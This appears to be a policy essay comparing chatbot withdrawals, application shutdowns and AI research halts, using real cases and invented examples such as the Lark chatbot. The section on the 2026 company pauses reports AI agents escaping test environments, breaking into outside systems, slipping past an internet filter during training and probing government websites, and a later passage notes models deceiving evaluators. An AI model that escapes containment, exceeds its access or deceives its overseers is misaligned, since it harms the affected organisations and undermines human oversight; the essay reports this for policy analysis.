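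The 0.1% figure also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because free users had lost access in August. If one user in 20 was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and had received 58 million views, so a small group became very visible. Their distress is no less real for that, but we can't tell from the number of posts how many people shared it, and the data leave out people who were upset but said nothing in public.

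Wu's study is more useful as evidence of what the protesters wanted. Among posts that made a specific demand, 42% asked OpenAI to keep or restore the model, and 46% asked the company to explain itself or take responsibility. A further 12% wanted a fairer transition, with more notice or a better substitute, and 1% asked for compensation or similar remedies. These shares are approximate because an AI model sorted the posts and Wu has not finished checking the results. Still, better communication would have met many of the demands at very little cost.

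A good substitute is harder to provide. OpenAI said it had used the complaints to make later models warmer and easier to customise, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were protesting partly because they found the replacement cold. OpenAI may have wanted to remove some of what they missed. It had already rolled back one version of GPT-4o for flattering people, and it presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. A provider that withdraws a model to remove such traits cannot give its most attached users an exact replacement.

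### Replika's sudden change

About half the users of Replika, an AI companion app, treat their companion as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, partly because children could see sexual content. Replika's owner responded by removing erotic role play for users everywhere, and companions that used to flirt abruptly began changing the subject.

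De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts in Replika forums on Reddit from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. To check for a seasonal pattern, the researchers compared the change with the same weeks in 2022 and found that the negative share had risen by 12 percentage points more in 2023.

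*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that posts about mental health rose from 0.13% of the total to 0.65%. If those shares refer to the same collection of posts, they represent about four posts before the change and 63 after it. Even this small number was serious, because some users described suicidal thoughts and moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for ever. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated how much they would mourn each loss, giving 75 for a pet, 64 for their Replika and 47 for a favourite brand. These people came from Replika's own online communities and were probably more attached than most. ChatGPT users also differ from them, as most want help with information or writing. The Replika results are a warning about a small group of chatbot users and should not be applied to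 all of them.

In late March 2023, Replika let people who had joined before February return to the old version. OpenAI similarly restored access to GPT-4o in August 2025. A lasting withdrawal rules out restoring access, so the company has to do more before the closing date.

### How much notice to give

OpenAI's own retirements show how little notice consumers sometimes get:

| What ended | Who lost it | Notice |
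|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | Most consumers | None |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 13 February 2026 | Most users | 15 days |
| GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT, 3 April 2026 | Businesses and educational institutions | 64 days |

The table counts notice for the 2026 retirements from 29 January. The April date comes from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, which also says that old conversations would continue with newer models. Businesses that used GPT-4o through the API kept it even longer. Amazon's terms for Claude Fable 5 promised at least six months.

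In all these cases, users could open the same app the next day and talk to a newer model. If a government withdrew every general-purpose chatbot, users would have no newer model to switch to, so 15 days would be far too short.

But longer notice is not always better, because any harm the chatbot causes will continue in the meantime. Suppose Larkspur, the invented company behind Lark, must close its chatbot. Closing it overnight would cause $60 million of disruption to users. Three months' notice would reduce that to $25 million, and a year's notice to $10 million. The best choice depends on how much harm Lark does each month, expressed in money:

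| Notice | Total cost if Lark does $1 million of harm a month | If $4 million | If $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Three months | $28 million | $37 million | $70 million |
| A year | $22 million | $58 million | $190 million |

In this example, a one-year phase-out is best when the harm is small, a three-month phase-out when it is moderate, and an overnight stop when it is severe. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for a real chatbot, but the example shows why people who agree that a chatbot is harmful may still disagree about how quickly to close it.

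The balance also differs between users. A lonely 14-year-old who talks to Lark all night may face more harm from using it and less disruption from losing it than a clinic that uses it to translate leaflets. A single closing date would be too late for one or too early for the other, so it would be better to close Lark in stages.

### A year-long plan

Larkspur could spread the closure over a year like this:

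1. At the start, it announces the closing date and the reason, stops accepting new users and stops selling subscriptions that run past that date.
2. Within a month, it lets users download their conversations, files and saved instructions in a format that other software can read.
3. After three months, it begins to limit use by children and to restrict the functions that do the most harm.
4. By the sixth month, it has moved exempt users and critical services to other tools.
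5. From the ninth month, it switches Lark off for an hour, then for a day, on dates it has announced. People who still depend on it will find out while it can still come back.
6. At the end of the year it closes Lark, but it keeps the downloads available for another three months.

Letting users download their files helps less than it seems to, because the files don't preserve the way Lark responded. A student can keep two years of explanations, and a business can keep the instructions it has refined, but another model may give quite different answers to the same instructions. Users need the files early enough to test them with a substitute.

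Restricting functions needs particular care. Replika caused a crisis when it removed one function but kept the companion, because users felt rejected by someone they knew. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Wu found many posts objecting to such changes. If Larkspur wants to end companionship in Lark, it should tell users beforehand and let them finish their conversations. It should also avoid theatrical farewells like the eulogy that OpenAI had GPT-4o write for itself at the launch of GPT-5, which was unlikely to comfort users grieving for the model.

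Closing a chatbot in stages also gives support services time to cope. Suppose one in 1,000 of Lark's million users needs to talk to a counsellor, and five counsellors can each take four new people a day. If Lark closes overnight, 1,000 people need help at once, and the last waits ten weeks. If it closes in stages that spread them evenly over 250 working days, four arrive each day, which one counsellor can handle.

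Exemptions should depend on need, which is not how companies decide now. When OpenAI withdrew older models from ChatGPT consumers in August 2025, large organisations kept them, according to VentureBeat, and free users did not get GPT-4o back. Companies have good commercial reasons to look after their biggest customers, but a blind person who uses a free account to read letters and food labels may have more to lose than a law firm.

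A charity could use Larkspur's API to offer that person a tool that reads labels and letters, so Larkspur could still close the Lark chatbot. If the government also shut down Larkspur's models, the charity would need a model from another company. Officials would also have to decide what proof to ask for, because a demanding medical form would exclude people who need the tool and a tick box would let in anyone who wanted to keep Lark.

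Organisations can do some of the preparation themselves. Security specialists told ITPro that companies should list every process that relies on a model, prepare a fallback for the important ones and avoid depending on one provider. This advice is sensible, although it comes from people who sell security software. The specialists expect small companies to have more trouble because they have less money to spend on alternatives. AI agents add another risk, because an agent whose model was switched off mid-task might leave a payment or a database change half finished. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% said that their organisation had no tested way to stop an agent while it was working.

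### A hospital and a student

Ashcombe, an invented hospital, uses Large through Larkspur's API to draft 80 discharge letters a day. Checking a draft takes a doctor five minutes, while writing a letter from scratch takes 15. Without their managers' knowledge, some nurses also use free Lark accounts on their phones to talk to patients who speak little English.

Dan, an invented 17-year-old, uses Lark to work through maths problems. He also talks to it most evenings, because he has few friends at his new school. His exams are in June.

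Suppose a government orders Larkspur to close Lark and shut down its models:

| | Overnight stop in May | A planned year, ending in July |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital letters | Doctors spend an extra 800 minutes a day writing, or about 13 hours. Some patients go home late. | The hospital tests another company's model for three months before it switches. |
| Hospital translation | Nurses have no substitute that night, and managers discover the problem from complaints. | A survey of staff reveals the use of Lark, and the hospital books interpreters. |
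| Dan's schoolwork | He loses his saved explanations a month before his exams and has had little practice without help. | He downloads his notes, and Lark gives him hints instead of answers from the autumn. |
| Dan's evenings | Lark disappears in the middle of a conversation. | His school knows the date and arranges for him to see a counsellor beforehand. |

If the order covered only Lark, the hospital's letters would continue but the translations would still stop. The hospital's managers might think they were safe because their contract was for the API. An inventory based only on contracts would miss the nurses' use of Lark on their phones.

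A year's notice would not solve all of Dan's problems. He might ignore it until June, as people often do with distant deadlines, or move to a foreign chatbot with fewer safeguards. The plan could also be unfair, because if Lark closed to under-18s in the spring, classmates who had already turned 18 could keep using it for revision while Dan could not. Ending access for everyone in his school year in July, after the exams, would treat them all alike, but he would keep talking to Lark in the evenings for a few more months.

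## How shutting down AI applications differs

Closing an AI application causes much less disruption than shutting down the model it runs on, and often achieves less, because the model can keep running without any particular application. If the invented Ashcombe hospital dropped its letter-writing tool, Larkspur would lose a little revenue and users of the Lark chatbot would notice nothing. If Larkspur shut down Large, the model behind the tool, Ashcombe's doctors would have to write their discharge letters from scratch, even if Lark stayed open.

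### What breaks when a model stops

OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3 and several related models from its API on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice. Software that still calls one of them will get an error, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Versions that customers have fine-tuned on their own examples will stop working the same day, and customers can't move them elsewhere because OpenAI holds the weights.

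Google is retiring two older Gemini models by sending requests for them to newer models from 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). This keeps applications running, but their answers and costs can change before anyone has tested them with the newer models.

The replacement can cost much more. Suppose a translation service sends GPT-5 mini a billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back. At OpenAI's prices per million tokens, it pays:

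- GPT-5 mini: 1,000 × $0.25 + 200 × $2 = $650
- GPT-6.1 Terra, the recommended replacement: 1,000 × $1 + 200 × $5 = $2,000
- GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model: 1,000 × $0.10 + 200 × $0.50 = $200

If Luna translates well enough, the service saves money. If the service needs Terra, its bill triples, and a small company might close it without being ordered to.

### AI that uses no chatbot model

Many applications would keep working if every chatbot model disappeared, because their tasks don't involve conversation. A typical fraud detector scores each card payment using details such as the amount, the place and the time since the last payment. It learned from past payments that turned out to be fraudulent. Software that looks for tumours in scans usually learned from images that doctors had labelled. A route planner searches a map for the quickest path, using estimates of traffic.

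Some products combine both kinds of AI. A bank might use a conventional fraud detector to stop a payment and a chatbot model to write the message explaining why. If the chatbot model were shut down, the bank could still stop the payment and send a standard message. An organisation that wants to know how a withdrawal would affect it has to check each part of a product separately, because the label "AI-powered" is used for both kinds.

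### China's companion features

Chinese rules on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, led three large companies to close one feature in their chatbots. The rules apply to services that offer sustained emotional interaction, not to workplace and productivity tools, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026).

ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao had let users create characters with a fixed personality and way of speaking, including tutors, assistants, boyfriends, pop idols and copies of dead relatives. Tencent removed this feature in June, and ByteDance and Alibaba removed theirs in July. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* that the companies had pulled their companion apps, but all three chatbots stayed open. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June, and they could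 still ask it for recipes or help with a spreadsheet. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI ‘girlfriends’, virtual companions may no longer be accessible in China*, one smaller companion app, NetEase Cloud Music's Miaoshi, announced that it would close completely.

The companies seem to have removed more than the rules required. The rules ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use humanlike services. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reports that providers must warn everyone else against excessive use and step in when they detect addictive behaviour. But the companies also removed the feature for adults and for people who had only made a tutor.

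ByteDance told users that it was adjusting the product's functions, but it more likely wanted to avoid the expense of sorting the characters. Users had created more than eight million of them on Doubao by 2024, and ByteDance would have had to work out which were companions and which of their owners were under 18.

But ByteDance stayed in the companion business. It gave users three months to move their characters to Maoxiang, a sister app, before it deleted them on 15 October, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, doubts that the rules will hold back AI companions much, partly because companies are working on such alternatives, NDTV's *Torn Apart* reports. The move could still help regulators, because a separate companion app can check ages and watch for overuse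 without doing the same to everyone who uses Doubao for other purposes.

Some users grieved, as the earlier protests over Replika and GPT-4o suggested they would. Others uninstalled the chatbots or urged people to call the authorities. A woman named Chen had exchanged 35,000 messages with a chatbot copy of her former boyfriend. She moved it to Maoxiang and paid to rebuild it on another platform, but told Sixth Tone it never felt the same.

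Both sides could cite Chen, who said the conversations had become an addiction that made her cling to the past, but also that she would gladly pay to have them back. Other users said that a character moved to a specialised app felt like an ordinary game character, according to Ginger River Review's *Big Tech Pulled the Plug. They Downloaded Their Lovers*. Reporters looked for people who were upset, so these interviews can't show how most users felt.

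### DeepSeek in federal offices

The American government instead banned applications based on the model they run on. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their computer systems. It made the order public only in October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*.

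The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). If an American company sells an agency a document-search tool that runs on a DeepSeek model, the agency has to remove it, even if DeepSeek's name appears nowhere in it. The armed forces and intelligence agencies have their own orders. The civilian order is broader because it includes products that use DeepSeek's technology, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

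DeepSeek's chatbot and models kept running, and Americans could still use them on their own computers. So although the order names a company that makes models, it is much narrower than a model shutdown.

The department's reasons apply to some of these products more than others. It worried mainly that whatever officials typed would go to servers in China, where the government could demand it. That is a good reason to remove DeepSeek's own app, but a company can run DeepSeek's published weights on a server in Virginia and send nothing to China. The department also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses. However, the research it cited had found faults in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which are little evidence of faults in the weights.

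Enforcement depends on knowing which model a product uses. TechRadar's *US Government issues order to remove all DeepSeek products and third-party services* notes that this is hard to tell when developers run DeepSeek's models themselves. Many contractors must now make reasonable enquiries, including about their subcontractors, and report any DeepSeek product within three business days of finding it, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). A contractor could still miss a tool whose maker doesn't disclose which model it uses. It is also unclear whether the order covers other models trained on DeepSeek's answers.

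Agencies had 60 days from the order to ask for an exception, for example if they needed a product for critical work (ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026)). If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice. Agencies presumably knew about the order by then, but a supplier that learned of it in October was too late to ask its agency to apply.

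DeepSeek is also the only Chinese developer the order names, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. A supplier could replace DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen and still comply, even though Qwen worries some of the same officials.

### OpenAI and Cursor

A company that supplies a model can also cut off an application, without first having to persuade a court or regulator. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI said it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular coding tool that Elon Musk's SpaceX had just bought. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that its contract let it cancel after a change of owner. It proposed 12 November as the last day, giving Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed, and said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime.

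OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service, because other Musk companies had broken them. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had done so. But the two companies also compete. Both sell AI models, and OpenAI has its own coding tool, Codex. It is hard to tell how much of the decision was about trust and how much about business.

Cursor would have survived the cut-off fairly easily. Its co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Users could have switched to Claude or one of Cursor's own models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explained that they could also have connected their own OpenAI API accounts, though not for features such as autocomplete and background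 agents. An application that relied entirely on OpenAI would have had 76 days to find another supplier.

The cut-off never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor, now called Grok Build, keeps access to OpenAI's models and gets the newest ones, with stronger protections on how SpaceX can use them.

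OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from the technology site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public. The episode is a reason not to rely on suppliers to police harmful applications, because although they can act quickly, a good enough commercial offer may change their minds.

### Bans on a use or a place

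Some American authorities ban particular uses of AI rather than chatbots or their models. Scribner reports that Illinois bars AI from treating mental-health patients on its own or making decisions about their therapy, but allows limited administrative and supporting uses. Nevada forbids AI systems to pose as mental-health providers. New York City's public schools have banned certain generative AI for students and limited some of its use in high schools.

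A ban on AI is easier to enforce in a particular place than for a particular purpose. A school can block websites on its own network, and a teacher can see a phone on a desk. These measures may be enough to protect an exam, but they don't stop students from using AI for homework at home on their own phones.

A ban on a use has a different problem, which is that a general-purpose chatbot can still do much of what the banned application did. Suppose Illinois closes a therapy app that runs on Large. One of its users, who has panic attacks, opens Lark and describes them. Lark asks when they started, explains a breathing exercise and suggests keeping a diary, much as the app did. The line between general information and treatment is hard to draw, and a conversation can cross it within a few messages. Pew found that many Americans already use chatbots for emotional support, so this would not be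 a rare case.

Withdrawing chatbots would not end AI therapy either:

| Way to get AI therapy | After a ban on AI therapy | After a withdrawal of general-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| A therapy app that uses Large through the API | Closes | Stays open |
| A therapy app with its own small model | Closes | Stays open |
| Describing panic attacks to Lark | Still possible, unless Lark refuses | Ends |
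| An open-weight model on a laptop | Still possible in practice | Still possible |

Somebody who wanted to stop AI therapy completely would need both measures, and a few determined people would still get round them.

Banning a use can still reduce it a great deal. When a therapy app closes, people stop seeing advertisements that promise therapy, and some will not think of asking Lark instead. The Chinese users' complaints suggest that a character with its own name and history is also hard to replace. But the people most attached to an application may be the most likely to look for a substitute, as Chen did, and may also be the people the ban was meant to protect.

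Banning specific uses works worst when the harm doesn't come from any particular use. For example, people may come to rely on a chatbot for essays, emails and everyday decisions, even though each of those uses looks harmless by itself. A list of banned uses long enough to deal with that dependence would amount to withdrawing the chatbot, but would require far more administrative work.

### Duties, age limits and blocked topics

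Regulators usually respond to this problem by making the provider change how the chatbot behaves. They can give providers general duties, set age limits or require chatbots to refuse certain topics.

China's rules bar services from having "replacing social interaction" as an objective, according to NDTV. A general-purpose chatbot can comply without changing anything. ByteDance can truthfully say that Doubao exists to answer questions, even if somebody talks to it for five hours a day. The duty to step in when use becomes addictive is more promising, because it depends on what users do. But the provider has to decide what counts as addictive, and it may lose money if it sets the limit low. A user who reaches the limit on one chatbot can also switch to another.

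California's Adam's Law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a plan for conversations about suicide and to alert parents when a child turns off the safety settings. The alerts work only if the company knows that the user is a child and how to reach a parent, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 would not trigger one.

Age limits also do not protect adults. Yan Yongqi, who had exchanged 280,000 messages with her virtual boyfriend on Doubao, was 19, according to NDTV Profit's *Beijing Edict Leaves Chinese With Virtual Lovers Heartbroken*. Chen was an adult too, so a rule that applied only to minors would not have affected either woman's companion. That is a good reason to prefer age limits for anyone who thinks adults should make their own choices, but a serious gap for anyone who worries about dependence in general.

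Blocking topics would apply to everyone, but it produces many false alarms. Suppose Lark's million users have 10 million conversations a week, and 1% of these, or 100,000, amount to therapy. Larkspur adds a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 2% of all other conversations:

- therapy blocked: 95% of 100,000 = 95,000
- therapy missed: 5,000
- harmless conversations blocked: 2% of 9.9 million = 198,000

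About two-thirds of the blocked conversations would be harmless. They might include a nurse asking about the symptoms of depression, or a novelist writing a scene in a therapist's office. Some people who wanted therapy would learn to get past the block by presenting their request as a short story.

Larkspur could make false alarms less harmful by having Lark answer and add a helpline number instead of refusing. The nurse would get her answer, but Lark would still be giving people the therapy that Illinois had banned.

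## How halting AI research differs

A research halt stops work that few outsiders see, such as training runs and experiments, whereas closing a chatbot or an application takes away something people already use. A research halt also affects the staff and chips that do the work. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their research in August and September 2026, while ChatGPT and Claude remained available.

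### The company pauses of 2026

The companies acted after a series of break-ins by their agents. OpenAI acknowledged that the system behind July's attack on Hugging Face had also got into four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from other companies' test environments and entered the systems of three organisations. At Meta, a badly configured test gave a model internet access, and the model hacked another company. Stan reported that Florida's motion against OpenAI also cites an attack on the coding service RubyGems and an agent's access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The motion would limit new models but leave existing ones in use.

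OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe how both companies paused some reinforcement learning in August. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that work.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What stopped | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its newest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run also stayed on hold | The largest run went ahead on 28 August |
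| 31 August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement-learning exercises, and outside tests of hacking ability | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and running its most capable models with tools | Once OpenAI is confident that it has additional safeguards |

OpenAI said the September pause followed an incident on the 20th, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

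A law against new pre-training runs would not have covered the reinforcement learning that both companies paused in August. OpenAI's September pause went beyond research because it also limited how the company could run finished models.

People using ChatGPT or Claude could not have noticed the August pauses, which the public knows about because the companies announced them. On 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had taken no "meaningful steps" to honour earlier promises to halt unsafe development. That was a little harsh on OpenAI, which had already paused for two weeks, although it had decided for itself what to stop and when to start again.

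### How the two acts compare

| | Chatbot withdrawal | Research halt |
|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | A service open to the public | Training runs, experiments, chips and staff inside companies |
| Who notices | Users, within minutes | Staff, and anyone the company tells |
| Who must take part | The providers that serve one country | Every capable developer, in every country |
| How outsiders check | They send the chatbot a question | They find the chips and learn what the chips are computing |
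| How it ends | The provider reloads the weights and reopens the service | Developers resume saved runs, but rivals may have moved ahead |
| Who bears the cost | Today's users and the providers | Investors, researchers and chipmakers; later, people who would have benefited from the missing models |

The biggest difference is that a country acting alone can achieve more by blocking a chatbot than by halting AI research. When OpenAI blocked access from Italy in 2023, Italians stopped sending ChatGPT their data, even though people in France could still use it. If Italy had banned the training of large models instead, Italians would still have faced the same risks from models trained in California.

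Timing also matters more for a research halt. If a government withdraws a faulty chatbot, the harm mostly stops. But once a company has trained a dangerous model, somebody can steal or misuse the weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes stopping before anyone trains such a model. Once one exists, governments would have to control both training and use.

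The people harmed by a research halt are harder to identify than ChatGPT users, who know what they would lose if it were withdrawn. A patient, for example, has no way of knowing whether a future model might have helped to cure their disease. That may be one reason about half of Americans support a pause in some polls.

Most existing law deals with products and services. As originally passed, Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model or system on the market. It also excludes models and systems made solely for scientific research. The Commission can ask a company to withdraw a released model, but the Act gives it little power to stop ordinary work on the next one.

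The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which could matter when agents escape from a test onto the public internet. A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will need more than 10^25 operations to train. An operation is one simple calculation, such as a multiplication, and 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The company can continue training after sending the notice.

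The American order against Claude Fable 5 affected both use and research, because it also barred many of Anthropic's foreign staff from the model.

### Money and chips

Chatbots use chips that AI research could use, but they also help pay for that research. Withdrawing a chatbot could therefore speed up research or slow it down.

Suppose Larkspur has 300 machines that cost $100,000 a year each. It uses 200 of them to train a new model. The job needs 2,000 machine-months, so it takes ten months. The other 100 machines answer requests, half from Lark's users and half from business customers. If we ignore other costs, Larkspur's revenue of $35 million covers the $30 million it spends on machines.

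If Lark closes, 50 machines become free, but revenue falls to $20 million. Two things could happen:

- Investors cover the shortfall. Research now has 250 machines, and the training takes 2,000 / 250 = 8 months.
- Investors refuse. Larkspur can afford only 200 machines, and its business customers need 50 of them. Research has 150, and the training takes 2,000 / 150 = about 13 months.

In 2024, OpenAI relied heavily on investors to pay for its computing. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on computing that year, with roughly $5 billion going to research and $2 billion to serving users. News organisations put its revenue for the year at about $3.7 billion.

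If OpenAI had moved all the computing that served users to research, its research computing would have grown by 40%. Closing only ChatGPT would have freed less, because some of that computing served API customers. These figures are two years old, and ChatGPT now has many more users, so closing it today would free far more chips and lose far more revenue.

Epoch AI also found that most of the research computing went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of released models. A halt that limits only the size of each training run could therefore leave much of a company's research unaffected.

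A research halt could make existing chatbots more profitable for the companies that sell them. Once it stopped training, Larkspur could save $20 million a year by giving up those 200 machines, or it could use some of them to make Lark faster. It would also have less reason to fear that a competitor would release something better.

Limiting the supply of chips would affect both AI research and chatbot services. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). If companies could not build more data centres, they would more often have to choose between training a new model and serving more users.

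### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on other advanced AI.

Sanders and Casar, who sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence, changed their definition of the term in September. Their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. An official could have argued that the best chatbots already did so. By September 23, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the sponsors' statement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover systems that could disempower humanity.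 The wording matters because a new federal department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would begin at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong it for years by leaving posts unfilled, or end it early by hiring quickly and writing weak rules.

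After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Regulators would have full access to companies' systems, staff and facilities, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

The bill could affect ChatGPT, even though its pause is aimed at development and Casar has said, according to Barrett, that nobody is coming to take away people's ChatGPT. Any company that sells advanced AI would eventually need a charter from the department, and the models behind the leading chatbots almost certainly exceed the threshold. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call. These include the capacity to deceive humans, and some existing models have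 deceived evaluators in tests.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk says means permanent dissolution. If OpenAI were dissolved for secretly training a forbidden model, ChatGPT could close too.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Supporters of a ban are also active in Britain, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and the campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries.

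### What an international halt would require

The idea of a worldwide limit on training is older than this bill. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on treaties about nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, have since worked out a detailed plan for an agreement led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence but keep existing AI in use.

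Their limits on training are much stricter than the bill's:

| Operations used to train a model | Sanders and Casar's pause | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10^22 | Does not apply | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Does not apply | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | Does not apply | Ban |
| 10^25 or more | Pause | Ban |

For example, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24. The American pause would allow a company to train another model of that size, but MIRI's agreement would not. People could still use both existing models.

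The agreement would work roughly like this:

1. Governments find the AI chips that already exist, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. They track new chips from the factory.
2. Owners move large groups of chips into monitored facilities. The limit outside these facilities would be the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common data-centre chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
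3. Inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, although tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the work.
4. Governments ban research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or help people evade the checks. Officials interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.
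5. Members restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. They can impose sanctions on violators and, if those fail, disrupt the forbidden project by other means.

Limiting research would probably mean limiting publication. Scher and colleagues cite American restrictions on publishing nuclear research as a precedent. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but still favor it here and use a calculation to explain why.

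Assume that each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about two years to reach the level at which the agreement bans training:

10^24 / (16 × 10^15) = 62.5 million seconds

But researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about 80 days, and after four years, in nine days. Eventually, inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues want to avoid.

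Keeping chatbots running makes a research halt harder to verify. If governments switched off every large group of AI chips, inspectors could look for buildings that were still using a lot of electricity. But if the chips are still allowed to run chatbots, inspectors have to tell whether a busy data centre is running them or training a model.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, also from MIRI, lists chips that can run models but cannot train them efficiently as one possible solution. It rates them as needing significant work. Such chips would also prevent a company that closed its chatbot from using the spare capacity for training.

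Some other measures are closer to ready. The paper gives its highest rating, meaning that no technical obstacles remain, to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and tracking key researchers. In a democracy, tracking researchers would be far more controversial than tracking chips. Chips that report their own location get the lowest rating because they have no working prototypes.

### The objections

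The most common objection to halting AI research is that rival countries would continue it. Scher and colleagues largely agree if only one country pauses. They estimate that a pause only in the United States would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries might gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. They therefore propose offering other countries access to AI infrastructure for joining and threatening sanctions if they refuse. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will.

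Some company leaders have set a similar condition. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too.

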